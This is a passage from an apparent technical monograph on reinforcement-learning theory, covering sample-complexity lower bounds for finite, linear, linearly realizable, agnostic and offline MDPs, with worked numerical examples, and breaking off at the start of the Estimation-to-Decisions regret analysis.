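Suppose $M_0$ is true, and consider for each $j$ the probability that the learner's final policy is good enough for $M_j$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so nearly all of them are tiny. Under $M_j$ itself the probability must be at least $1-\delta$. By the data-processing inequality, the two histories must therefore differ by a divergence of about $\log(1/\delta)$ for almost every $j$, which takes about $W^2\log(1/\delta)/(16\varepsilon^2)$ plays of each arm. Summing over the arms, Domingues and colleagues obtain an expected number of episodes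 of at least

$$\frac{1}{3456}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

for $\varepsilon\le H/24$ and $\delta\le1/16$. In the example, with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sum itself gives about 3,300 episodes. The learner needs this long even though every policy is optimal under $M_0$, because it cannot stop before it has ruled out the other models. An algorithm called BPI-UCBVI matches the rate.

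These bounds assume that the horizon is long enough for the learner to cross the tree. If the number of states exceeds about $A^{H/3}$, Domingues and colleagues use a smaller tree and replace $S$ in the bounds by $A^{H/3-2}$, which makes the bounds exponential in the horizon.

### With a simulator

A generative model spares the learner the journey, because it can request a sample of the next state from any state and action. The classical result concerns MDPs without episodes, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that estimating the optimal action values to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

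$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to a factor of $\log(SA/\delta)$, and that a simple algorithm needs no more. The 2026 monograph on reinforcement learning by Chen and colleagues gives a new proof based on Fano's method, which also covers finding a policy that is good from every starting state.

Two states and one action are enough to show where the cubic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability $p$. Otherwise it moves permanently to state 2, where the reward is 0. The value of state 1 is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. Chen and colleagues choose $p$ so that $1-p$ is about $(1-\gamma)/3$ and compare $p$ with $p+\alpha$.

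- Raising $p$ by $\alpha$ raises the value by about $\alpha$ times the square of the effective horizon, up to a constant. The process can leave at any of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and leaving forfeits a reward of about $1/(1-\gamma)$. A change in value of order $\varepsilon$ therefore needs only an $\alpha$ of order $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$.
- One sample contributes about $\alpha^2/(1-p)$ to the divergence, which is of order $(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2/(1-\gamma)=(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2$. The division by $1-p$ is there because departures are rare, so their frequency has little noise.

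For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the probability of leaving is 0.34 percent in one model, which has value 75, and 0.30 percent in the other, which has value 77. With 3,000 samples, any estimator misses the value by more than 1 on one of the two models with probability above 10 percent.

To make the lower bound depend on $S$ and $A$, the proof gives each of $S-1$ rewarding states its own set of $A$ actions. In the base model, the first action is best in every state. Each alternative model makes a different action best in a single state, so there are $1+(S-1)(A-1)$ models in total. Fano's method then adds a factor of $\log(SA)$ to the number of samples needed for every state-action pair.

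### A bound from November 2026

For episodes of length $H$ whose transitions change with the step, the corresponding number is $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ sampled transitions. The MDP with the waiting room cannot be used to prove this, because a simulator lets the learner query a leaf directly. One query then replaces a whole episode, so $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough for that MDP.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) uses a family of MDPs in which the choice of action matters at every step. From each of $S-1$ decision states, the learner moves to an absorbing state with reward 1 per step with probability $p+\alpha$ if it takes the favourable action for that state and step, and with probability $p-\alpha$ if it takes any other action. If it is not absorbed, it moves to a random decision state. Since $p+\alpha$ is at most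 $1/(2H)$, the learner is still choosing actions at the last step with probability at least 1/2.

A rough calculation gives the rate. Missing the favourable action at one step reduces the expected return by about $\alpha$ times the number of remaining steps, so a learner that always misses it loses order $\alpha H^2$ per episode. This loss is of order $\varepsilon$ when $\alpha$ is of order $\varepsilon/H^2$. With $p$ of order $1/H$, each query then adds order $\alpha^2/p$, or $\varepsilon^2/H^3$, to the divergence. The learner therefore needs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries for each of the $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action.

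The theorem is that for every algorithm with at most $N$ queries there is an MDP in the family on which

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Risk}]\ \ge\ c\,\min\Big\{H,\ H^2\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}}\Big\}$$

for a universal constant $c$. The algorithm may choose its queries adaptively and use unlimited memory. The first state is uniform over the decision states, since otherwise a single state could account for all the reward at stake in a short episode.

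This bound also limits learners without a simulator, because a learner with one can play out an episode using $H-1$ queries. Setting $N=T(H-1)$ gives a risk of order $\sqrt{H^3SA/T}$ after $T$ episodes. Converting risk to regret then gives a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, the same rate as with the waiting room. For $S=10$, $A=2$, $H=30$ and $\varepsilon=1$, with constants set to one, the learner needs 540,000 episodes, or 16.2 million queries. In the worst case, a simulator therefore does not reduce the order of the number of transitions needed.

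Barua and Khodadadian match the bound up to logarithmic factors with natural policy gradient, which updates the policy directly. Each iteration samples next states for every step, state and action, estimates the action values $\hat Q$ from the last step backwards, multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta\hat Q}$, and rescales. The guarantee covers the final policy, whereas many earlier results for such methods cover only an average or the best of the iterates. The constants are large. In the example above, the guarantee for the version that doubles its sample size every iteration requires about 78 billion queries.

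Methods that estimate the transition probabilities and then plan as if the estimates were exact had already reached this rate. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that, in the discounted setting, these methods reach it at every accuracy level without the random perturbation of rewards that earlier proofs needed.

### Linear and linear mixture processes

With function approximation, $S$ and $A$ can be very large, so the bound has to depend on the dimension of the function class instead. Two common assumptions make the transition probabilities linear. This is much stronger than assuming that only $Q^\star$ is linear, under which learning can require exponentially many episodes.

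In a linear MDP the learner knows a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ for every state and action, and

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\xi_h\rangle,$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\xi_h$ are unknown. Averaging any function $V$ of the next state then gives $\langle\phi(s,a),\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\rangle$, so the action values of every policy are linear in the same features. A finite MDP is the case $d=SA$ with one feature per state-action pair.

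In a linear mixture MDP the features also depend on the next state, and

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s'\mid s,a),\theta_h\rangle$$

with an unknown vector $\theta_h$ of length $d$. One can think of a robot with $d$ physics simulators whose predictions the real world mixes in unknown proportions. Here the learner has only $d$ numbers to find per step, whereas $\mu_h$ in a linear MDP is an unknown vector for every possible next state.

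*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, proves a lower bound that holds for both classes. The hard MDP is a chain of states $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and a goal state that pays 1 per step until the episode ends. An action is a vector $a$ of $d-1$ signs. In state $x_h$ it leads to the goal with probability

$$\frac1H+\langle\mu_h,a\rangle$$

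and otherwise to $x_{h+1}$. The entries of $\mu_h$ are $\pm1/(4\sqrt{2HT})$, and their signs are unknown and differ from step to step. This probability is linear in the vector $(1,a)$, so the chain is a linear mixture MDP, and one extra feature makes it a linear MDP.

Each step of the chain is thus a linear bandit whose actions are the corners of a cube, with rewards of 0 or 1 and a success probability near $1/H$. The lower bound from the section on linear bandits is of order $d\sqrt T$, but it is smaller when successes are rare. Here it implies that the learner loses at least $(d-1)\sqrt{T/H}/(8\sqrt2)$ expected successes at each step over $T$ episodes.

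In the first half of the chain, entering the goal now is worth at least $H/3$ more than going on, and the learner gets that far with probability at least 1/3. Each forgone success therefore costs at least $H/10$. Adding up the $H/2$ steps gives

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ \frac H{10}\cdot\frac H2\cdot\frac{(d-1)\sqrt{T/H}}{8\sqrt2}=\frac{(d-1)\sqrt{H^3T}}{160\sqrt2}$$

on some MDP, for $T\ge(d-1)^2H/2$. For $d=101$, $H=30$ and a million episodes, this is about 73,000. Zhou and colleagues write the rate as $dH\sqrt T$ because their $T$ counts steps. Replacing it by $HT$ gives $d\sqrt{H^3T}$.

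The factor $H^{3/2}$ arises differently here than in the waiting room, where the learner has a single bandit with $H$ times as many arms. The learner now has about $H/2$ separate bandits, and their losses add up. Together with the value of a success, this gives a factor of $H^2$. Successes are rare and therefore have low noise, which divides the factor by $\sqrt H$. If the goal were easy to reach, most episodes would leave the chain after a few steps and the later bandits would hardly matter.

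The chain has only $H+2$ states, so the difficulty comes from its $2^{d-1}$ actions. A finite MDP is a linear MDP with $d=SA$ whose features are standard unit vectors, like the arms of an ordinary bandit. Its rate $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ is smaller than $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}=\sqrt d$. The regret rates for linear bandits on the simplex and the cube differ by the same factor.

### Algorithms that reach the linear bound

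Zhou and colleagues match their lower bound for linear mixture MDPs with the algorithm UCRL-VTR$^+$. It predicts the estimated value of the next state by linear regression on the features, adds a bonus for uncertainty and plays the policy that looks best. Its predecessor UCRL-VTR gives every observation the same weight and has regret of order $dH^2\sqrt T$, a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound.

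The new algorithm divides each squared error by an estimate of the variance of the next state's value. A value can be as large as $H$, so its variance at a single step can be of order $H^2$. But the variances over a whole episode also sum to order $H^2$, because they are parts of the variance of the total reward. Assuming the worst case at every step therefore overstates the total variance by a factor of $H$ and the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

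The upper and lower bounds match when $d\ge H$ and $T$ is at least $d^4H+d^3H^2$, up to logarithms. For $d=100$ and $H=30$, with constants set to one, that threshold is about 3.9 billion episodes, whereas the lower bound applies from 150,000. For linear MDPs, the LSVI-UCB++ algorithm of He, Zhao and colleagues (2023) achieves the rate $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, also for large $T$ and up to logarithms.

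## When only the optimal values or the policies are assumed to be simple

In a linear MDP, the action values of every policy are linear in the known features. To act optimally, a learner needs only one of these functions, $Q^\star$. Suppose it knows merely that

$$Q^\star_h(s,a)=\langle\phi_h(s,a),\theta\rangle$$

for known feature vectors $\phi_h(s,a)$ of length $d$ and one unknown vector $\theta$. The learner then has only $d$ numbers to find. With one state and $H=1$ this is a linear bandit, which a learner can solve with a number of rounds polynomial in $d$. For longer horizons the question was open until Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, showed that any learner may need a number of samples that is exponential in $d$ or in $H$, even with a simulator.

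### Hundreds of millions of nearly orthogonal actions

The hard MDPs have $k$ actions, and each action $a$ has its own unit vector $v_a$. One hidden action $a^\star$ is best in every state. Any two distinct vectors are nearly orthogonal, with $|\langle v_a,v_b\rangle|\le\gamma$ for a small $\gamma$.

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 exactly orthogonal vectors, but for far more nearly orthogonal ones. Fill each vector with 4,000 random entries of $\pm1/\sqrt{4000}$. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of 4,000 random signs, with a standard deviation of 0.016. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds $\gamma=1/5$ in absolute value with probability at most

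$$2e^{-4000\,\gamma^2/2}=2e^{-80}\approx4\cdot10^{-35}.$$

Among $k=e^{20}$ vectors, about 485 million, there are $1.2\cdot10^{17}$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that are too close is about $4\cdot10^{-18}$. Because this is less than 1, some choice of signs gives no such pairs. In general, there are at least $e^{\gamma^2d/8}$ such vectors in $d$ dimensions, which is exponential in $d$ for any fixed $\gamma$.

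The states form a tree. In any state, $a^\star$ gives a reward immediately and ends the episode. Before the last stage, any other action gives no reward and leads one level down. Repeating an action on the same path ends the episode without reward, because the construction relies on inner products between different vectors. At the last stage, every action other than $a^\star$ gives a reward of 1 with probability at most $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

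With $\gamma=1/5$, the features of an action that is new on its path are

$$\phi_h(s,a)=\big(c_h,\ 2^{H-h+1}\sigma_{s,a}v_a\big),\qquad\theta=\beta\,(1,v_{a^\star}),$$

where $c_h$ is a number that depends only on the stage and $\sigma_{s,a}$ lies between 1/5 and 1. In the first state $\sigma_{s,a}=1$, so $a^\star$ is better than any other action by at least $0.8\cdot2^H\beta$. Weisz and colleagues choose $\beta=\frac13 2^{-H}$, which makes this gap at least 0.26.

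In the first state, the reward of $a^\star$ is about 0.53, and the other actions have values between 0.13 and 0.27, which equal the reward of $a^\star$ one step later. The reward of $a^\star$ roughly halves with every stage, and for $H=30$ it is below $10^{-9}$ at the end.

The learner knows the features, so they must not reveal the hidden action $a^\star$. Weisz and colleagues therefore compute each $\sigma_{s,a}$ as if $a$ were the hidden action. The Bellman equation then holds whichever action is hidden.

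In a linear bandit with the same values, the learner would soon learn $\theta$ from the rewards of ordinary actions. In the tree, the learner cannot observe the value of an ordinary action, because collecting that value requires playing $a^\star$ next. The reward of an ordinary action is an unbiased sample of its value only at the last stage, and for $H=30$ that sample is 1 with probability at most one in 3.2 billion.

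### Counting the queries

For the proof, let $M_0$ be the same tree with no special action and no rewards. For any learner that makes $n\le k/4$ queries, there is an action $a$ that the learner leaves untried under $M_0$ with probability at least 3/4. Let $a$ be the hidden action. Until the learner queries $a$, its observations are the same as under $M_0$ unless a reward of 1 appears at the last stage. It therefore misses $a$ with probability at least $\frac34(1-\beta)^n$, which is more than 9/16 when $n\le(1/\beta-1)/3.5$.

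A learner that has not found $a$ cannot name it reliably, and naming any other action costs more than 1/4. Weisz and colleagues conclude that a learner whose policy is always within 9/128 of the best needs at least $9n/32$ queries on average, where

$$n=\Big\lfloor\min\Big\{\frac k4,\ \frac{1/\beta-1}{3.5}\Big\}\Big\rfloor.$$

The lower bound on the number of queries has the form $\min\{e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H)\}$. With $d=4{,}001$ and $H=30$, the first term is 121 million and the second is 920 million, and the learner needs at least about 34 million queries. With $H=20$, the second term is smaller and the bound is about 250,000.

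A smaller $\gamma$ lets the values grow faster from one stage to the next but allows fewer actions. With $\gamma=d^{-1/4}$, the two terms are of order $e^{\sqrt d/8}$ and roughly $(d^{1/4}/2)^H$. An exponential lower bound requires a long horizon. Weisz and colleagues also show that least-squares value iteration, which fits $Q^\star$ by regression from the last stage backwards, needs at most order $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries for an error of $\delta$, up to logarithms, which is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\delta$ when $H=2$.

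### A constant gap helps only with a simulator

This construction depends on differences in value between actions that become exponentially small towards the end of the episode. A suboptimality gap rules this out: in every state, the best action is better than every suboptimal one by at least a constant. With a simulator, this assumption makes learning efficient. The learner queries the last stage at well-chosen states and actions and estimates the values there by regression. Once the error is smaller than half the gap, the action with the highest estimated value is optimal. The learner can then play optimally from that stage on, so it observes unbiased returns for the stage before, and it repeats this back to the first stage. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved that the number of queries is polynomial in $d$, $H$, the inverse gap and the inverse accuracy.

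An online learner can't jump to the last stage. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, construct MDPs in which it almost never gets there. They again use $m$ nearly orthogonal vectors, now with $\gamma=1/6$. There is one state for each action and one extra state, which the learner can't leave and in which it can earn at best 0. An ordinary action $b$ in state $a$ leads to state $b$ with probability

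$$\langle v_a,v_b\rangle+2\gamma,$$

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the extra state. The hidden action $a^\star$ pays between 1/6 and 1/2 in every state except its own, where it pays 1/8, and it then leads to the extra state. Small negative rewards for ordinary actions make $Q^\star$ exactly linear, and $a^\star$ is better than any other action by at least 1/24 in every state.

The learner gets information about $a^\star$ from an episode only if it plays $a^\star$ or is still outside the extra state at the last step. For $H=30$, the second event has probability at most $2^{-29}$, or about one in 537 million. On average the learner leaves the other states after two steps, so it tries at most two actions per episode. In 4,000 dimensions there are about 1.1 million actions, and after 100,000 episodes the learner will have tried fewer than a fifth of them. The general theorem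 is that every online learner needs a number of samples exponential in $\min\{d,H\}$ to come within 0.05 of the best policy with probability above 0.1.

The same MDPs are easy to solve with a simulator. The rewards at the last step are exact, linear in $\theta$ and not small, so about 4,000 queries determine $\theta$. A simulator gives no such advantage in finite MDPs.

Wang and colleagues also show that the bound stays exponential when, for every state, some policy reaches it with certainty, so hard-to-reach states do not explain the bound. They change the MDPs so that $a^\star$ leads to a special state from which the learner can reach every other state, but the learner has to find $a^\star$ first.

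### The same bounds from the decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues list $2^d$ for reinforcement learning with linear $Q^\star$ in their 2021 table of bounds that follow from the coefficient. Both constructions fit the pattern in which the coefficient stays constant until the radius is very small, then drops to zero. Since only the final policy counts here, the relevant version of the coefficient is the one for risk, with $q$ for exploring and $p$ for the final policy.

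Consider the tree with a simulator, and treat each query as one round. Take $M_0$ as the reference. It belongs to the class, since its $Q^\star$ is zero everywhere, which is linear with $\theta=0$. Whatever $q$ and $p$ are, there is an action $a$ that $q$ queries and $p$ plays first with a total probability of at most $2/k$. Let the opponent make $a$ the hidden action. The outcome of a query differs between the two models only if the query uses $a$ or returns a reward at the last stage, so the average squared Hellinger distance is at most

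$$\frac4k+2\beta.$$

The final policy nearly always starts with a wrong action and loses at least 0.26. The coefficient therefore stays at about 1/4 until $\varepsilon^2$ falls to the order of $1/k+2^{-H}$, and the learner needs on the order of $\min\{k,2^H\}$ queries.

For the online MDPs of Wang and colleagues a round is an episode. The reference is the model without a hidden action, which may lie outside the class. An episode tries at most two actions on average and rarely survives to the last step, so there is an $a$ for which the average squared distance is at most

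$$\frac6m+\frac4{2^H}.$$

The loss is about 1/24, and the bound is again exponential. With a simulator, $q$ can query the last step directly, where the rewards reveal $\theta$, so the coefficient no longer gives an exponential bound.

### Assumptions that restore efficient learning

The tree has deterministic transitions, and its only noise is in the tiny rewards at the last stage. Without that noise, an ordinary action at the last stage would always give its mean reward, and about 4,000 queries would reveal $\theta$, however small the rewards. For MDPs with deterministic rewards and transitions, Weisz and colleagues cite a 2013 algorithm by Wen and Van Roy that chooses a suboptimal action at most $d$ times in any number of episodes. Foster and colleagues give a matching lower bound of order $d$ for this case.

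Learning with a simulator is also efficient if the action values of all policies are linear in the features, as two groups showed in 2019 and 2020. With this assumption, unlike with linear $Q^\star$ alone, the learner can evaluate its current policy. It follows that policy, fits the observed returns by regression, improves the policy and repeats. The returns average to exactly the values it wants to estimate, so it never has to imitate a policy it doesn't know. Linear transitions are an even stronger assumption, and they make online learning efficient as well.

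Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which an online learner can use the gap. Regression with an approximately optimal policy fails when the policy is very bad in a few rarely visited states, because these states can distort the fitted $\theta$ far out of proportion to their frequency.

- Under a low-variance condition, the average squared loss over the states that a policy visits is at most a constant times the square of its average loss.
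- Under a hypercontractivity condition, the features that a policy meets don't have rare extreme values. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a cube satisfy it.

Under either condition, a polynomial number of episodes is enough, regardless of the number of actions. In the hard MDPs, both constants are exponentially large for some policies.

Both lower bounds use exponentially many actions, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a polynomial number is enough. Replacing a choice among 485 million actions with 29 yes-or-no choices does not work, because the value of a half-finished choice is a maximum over all ways of completing it and need not be linear. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) uses a different construction to prove an exponential lower bound for learners with a simulator, using only about $\min\{d^{1/4},\sqrt H\}$ actions, or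 10 actions for $d=10{,}000$ and $H=100$ with constants set to one. If the number of actions is a fixed constant and the optimal state values $\max_aQ^\star_h(s,a)$ are linear, the TensorPlan algorithm needs only polynomially many queries.

### When the values are only nearly linear

If linearity holds only approximately, exponential lower bounds are much easier to prove. Du and colleagues proved one in the same 2020 paper that gave the algorithm for a simulator with a gap. In a binary tree of depth 30 where one of the $2^{30}$ final actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, any learner needs on the order of a billion attempts to find the rewarded action. Suppose each final action has its own vector, with pairwise inner products of at most 0.1, and $\theta$ is the vector of the rewarded action. The linear prediction is then exactly 1 for that action and within 0.1 of the true value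 for all others. By the count above, about 16,600 dimensions are enough. The same construction works at every level of the tree and for the values of every policy.

This does not contradict the positive results for policies with linear values. When the values of all policies are within $\epsilon$ of linear, the algorithms behind those results guarantee a loss of order $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$. In the example, $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$ is about 13, but no policy can lose more than 1, so the guarantee is vacuous there. It is informative only when the error is well below $1/\sqrt d$. Reducing the loss to order $\epsilon$ raises the number of queries needed from polynomial to exponential.

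### Assuming only a class of policies

Agnostic reinforcement learning drops all assumptions about values. The learner has a class $\mathcal P$ of policies, such as those a given neural network can represent, and tries to do nearly as well as the best policy in the class, which need not be optimal for the MDP. This requires less prior knowledge than a class of value functions. Li (2025) notes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that taking the greedy policy of each function turns a value class into a policy class of the same size, but a policy class does not give a value class.

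Some structure is still necessary. For some policy classes, every learner needs at least order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\mathcal P|,\ SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, even with a simulator. Up to logarithms and a factor of $H$, simple methods achieve this for every class. A learner can run each policy in turn, apply an algorithm for finite MDPs, or play random actions and evaluate each policy on the episodes that happen to agree with it.

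The bound is much too pessimistic for many classes. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that the spanning capacity $\mathfrak C(\mathcal P)$ determines the sample complexity for learners with a simulator. The spanning capacity is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in $\mathcal P$ can reach at a single step of a deterministic MDP. It depends only on the policies and never exceeds $\min\{A^H,|\mathcal P|,SA\}$.

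Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and a million states at each of 30 steps. For each state, the class contains the policy that takes action 1 there and action 0 everywhere else, so it has 30 million policies. In any deterministic MDP, though, a policy follows the same path as the policy that always takes action 0, unless that path passes through the state where it takes action 1. This happens for only 30 policies, one per step, so the class reaches at most 31 state-action pairs at any step, and its spanning capacity is 31.

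Jia and colleagues prove that with a simulator, for every policy class, the number of samples needed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with probability $1-\delta$ lies between the orders

$$\frac{\mathfrak C(\mathcal P)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal P)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal P|}\delta.$$

The lower bound applies to each class, whereas the earlier one only showed that some hard class exists. The proof takes the deterministic MDP that attains the spanning capacity and makes the reachable state-action pairs at its last step the arms of a bandit. Each arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, except for one arm with a slightly higher probability. Each episode plays exactly one of these arms, and knowing all the transitions doesn't help.

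For the upper bound, the learner uses the simulator to draw one next state and one reward for each state-action pair it needs, and reuses them for all policies. This fixes a deterministic copy of the MDP in which it can evaluate every policy in $\mathcal P$ with at most $H\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal P)$ queries. Averaging each policy's value over order $\log|\mathcal P|/\varepsilon^2$ such copies gives accurate estimates for all policies at once. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants set to one, this takes about 1.6 million queries, while trying the policies one by one takes 3 billion episodes.

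The exponential lower bound for linear $Q^\star$ looks unsurprising given the spanning capacity of the relevant policies. In the tree, these are the $k$ policies that each always play one fixed action. They reach $k$ different state-action pairs at the first step, so their spanning capacity is $k$, although $\log k$ is only 20.

### Why online learners need more than the spanning capacity

The simulator's lower bound also holds online, and if all transitions are deterministic so does the upper bound, because the learner always returns to the same states. With random transitions the upper bound fails. For every $\ell$ from 2 to $H$, Jia and colleagues construct a class of order $1/\varepsilon^\ell$ policies whose spanning capacity is at most of order $H^{4\ell+2}$, but for which some MDP forces an online learner to collect at least order

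$$\min\big\{\varepsilon^{-\ell},\,2^{H/3}\big\}$$

episodes, for a suitable range of $\varepsilon$. Any guarantee polynomial in $\mathfrak C$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ would have a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$, and a large enough $\ell$ contradicts it.

The hard MDP consists of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, and each episode starts in a random one. For $H=30$ that is about $10^{18}$ locks, so the learner practically never sees the same one twice. In about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the locks, following the best policy throughout gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and any deviation lowers this probability to 1/2. In the others, it is always 1/2. The states look random, so the learner can't tell whether it has made a mistake or even whether its actions affect the reward in its current lock. Its only feedback is one random binary reward at the end of each episode. With a simulator, it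 could return to the same lock until it had solved it.

Any two policies in this class also differ in many states, so testing one gives little information about the others. Jia and colleagues show that online learning is efficient for classes that have a small spanning capacity and are also "sunflowers". A sunflower has a core of $K$ policies, and each policy in the class can differ from the core only by passing through one of at most $D$ states of its own. The class with 30 million policies has $D=1$ and a core of 31 policies: one that always plays 0 and, for each step, one that plays 1 at that step only. The learner can run these 31 policies and reuse the episodes to evaluate all the others. Neither property alone is sufficient for efficient online learning, and no known property of a policy class is both necessary and sufficient.

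Coverability measures the difficulty of a particular MDP. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs at a step, of the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches the pair. The spanning capacity is its largest value over all MDPs. Learners with a suitable class of value functions can exploit a small coverability, but Li shows that learners with only a policy class can't. Even with a simulator and constant coverability, there is a setting in which they need a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity, which is exponential in $H$ there. If a learner can ask for an expert's action values and the expert's policy belongs to the class, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the spanning capacity. If the expert's policy is outside the class, that number may have to grow at least linearly with the spanning capacity.

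### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot choose its data. It receives $n$ transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, with the state-action pairs drawn from some distribution $\mu$. It can't expect to do well if the data contain none of the pairs that a good policy visits. Partial coverage requires only that the optimal policy visits no pair much more often than that pair is drawn from $\mu$, so other policies may visit pairs that are missing from the data.

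Earlier work had shown that partial coverage and a class containing $Q^\star$ are not enough for sample-efficient offline reinforcement learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that adding Bellman completeness is still not enough. Completeness means that, for any function in the class, adding the reward to the best value the function assigns to the next state gives a function in a known class. This condition normally lets a learner narrow down $Q^\star$ efficiently.

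The counterexample has a class of only four functions. At the start, actions $u$ and $v$ give a reward of 1 with probabilities $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$, but the learner doesn't know which is better. The better action leads to a random state in a large group $B$, and the other leads to a random state in a large group $A$. Every state in $B$ leads to a single state $s_B$, and every state in $A$ leads to a single state $s_A$. In $s_B$, action $z$ gives a reward of 1. In $s_A$, $z$ gives 0, and one of two other actions, $x$ and $y$, gives 1. The data contain only action $z$ in both $s_A$ and $s_B$, and trying the wrong one of $x$ and $y$ can lose 2 units of reward.

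Under the optimal policy every state in either group is worth 1, so the value functions don't show which group a state belongs to. The learner can find out which of $u$ and $v$ leads to $B$ in two ways. It can compare their rewards, which takes order $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or it can find a state that appears in one sample as the result of $u$ or $v$ and in another as the start of a move to $s_A$ or $s_B$. By the birthday paradox, that takes order $\sqrt S$ samples. To reach a loss of $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs at least order

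$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

samples. With 100 million states and $\Delta=0.01$, the minimum is 10,000.

Usually a learner that confuses two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$. Here a wrong guess leads to $s_A$, where the action that earns the missing reward isn't in the data, so choosing between $u$ and $v$ uniformly at random loses about 1/2 on average. An online learner could identify the right action by playing $u$ once and observing the next state. A dataset of whole episodes would also contain this information, so Liu and colleagues lengthen the MDP for that case. The minimum in the bound then also includes $2^H$, and the bound weakens by a factor polynomial in $H$.

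To describe what more is needed, Liu and colleagues adapt the decision-estimation coefficient. The data first leave a set $\mathcal Q$ of plausible optimal value functions, and with it a set $\mathcal M_{\mathcal Q}$ of models whose $Q^\star$ lies in $\mathcal Q$. The coefficient is

$$\min_p\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal Q}}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)\big]-\gamma\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}D^{\pi_M}(Q\,\|\,M)\Big\},$$

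where $D^{\pi}(Q\,\|\,M)$ measures how badly $Q$ violates the Bellman equation of $M$ along the path of $\pi$. In the online coefficient the learner's own policy determines how much information it gains. Offline, its policy produces no data, so the penalty uses the best policy of each candidate model, which the data cover if that model is true. The learner's loss is at most the coefficient plus $\gamma$ times the same discrepancy for the true model.

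Minimising over $p$ can lead to a safe compromise. Suppose two functions remain plausible. Action $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0 under one, the reverse is true under the other, and a third action is worth 0.99 under both. The usual pessimistic method picks one of the functions and plays its best action, so it can lose 1. A learner that minimises the coefficient can play the third action and lose 0.01.

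If the best action in every state is better than the rest by at least $\Delta$, the coefficient is at most of order $H^2/(\gamma\Delta^2)$, plus $\gamma$ times the discrepancy for the true model. With completeness and partial coverage, that discrepancy shrinks like $1/n$. With the best $\gamma$, the loss is of order $1/(\Delta\sqrt n)$ for fixed $H$ and coverage, so order $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$ samples are enough. The dependence on $\Delta$ matches the lower bound when $S$ is large, but the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is worse by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

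A penalty on policies that deviate from a given reference policy can replace the gap. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the value function, so a small error in the values can no longer completely flip the choice between $u$ and $v$. For the penalised objective, Liu and colleagues need order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, whereas the best earlier bound was of order $1/\varepsilon^4$.

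## Whether any algorithm reaches the bounds

In a 2021 paper, Foster and colleagues introduced the first version of the decision-estimation coefficient and a general method for designing algorithms, called Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). An E2D algorithm chooses its decisions by solving the game that defines the coefficient, so the coefficient appears in both its regret guarantee and the lower bound.

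### Estimate, solve the game, play

Each round has the same steps:

1. An estimation method uses the data so far to compute a guess $\hat M^t$ of the true model.
2. The algorithm solves the offset game with $\hat M^t$ as the reference model. The solution is a distribution $p^t$ over decisions.
3. The algorithm draws $\pi^t$ from $p^t$, plays it, and adds the outcome to the data.

The regret analysis takes one line. Write $D^t(\pi)$ for the squared Hellinger distance between $M^\star(\pi)$ and $\hat M^t(\pi)$. Then

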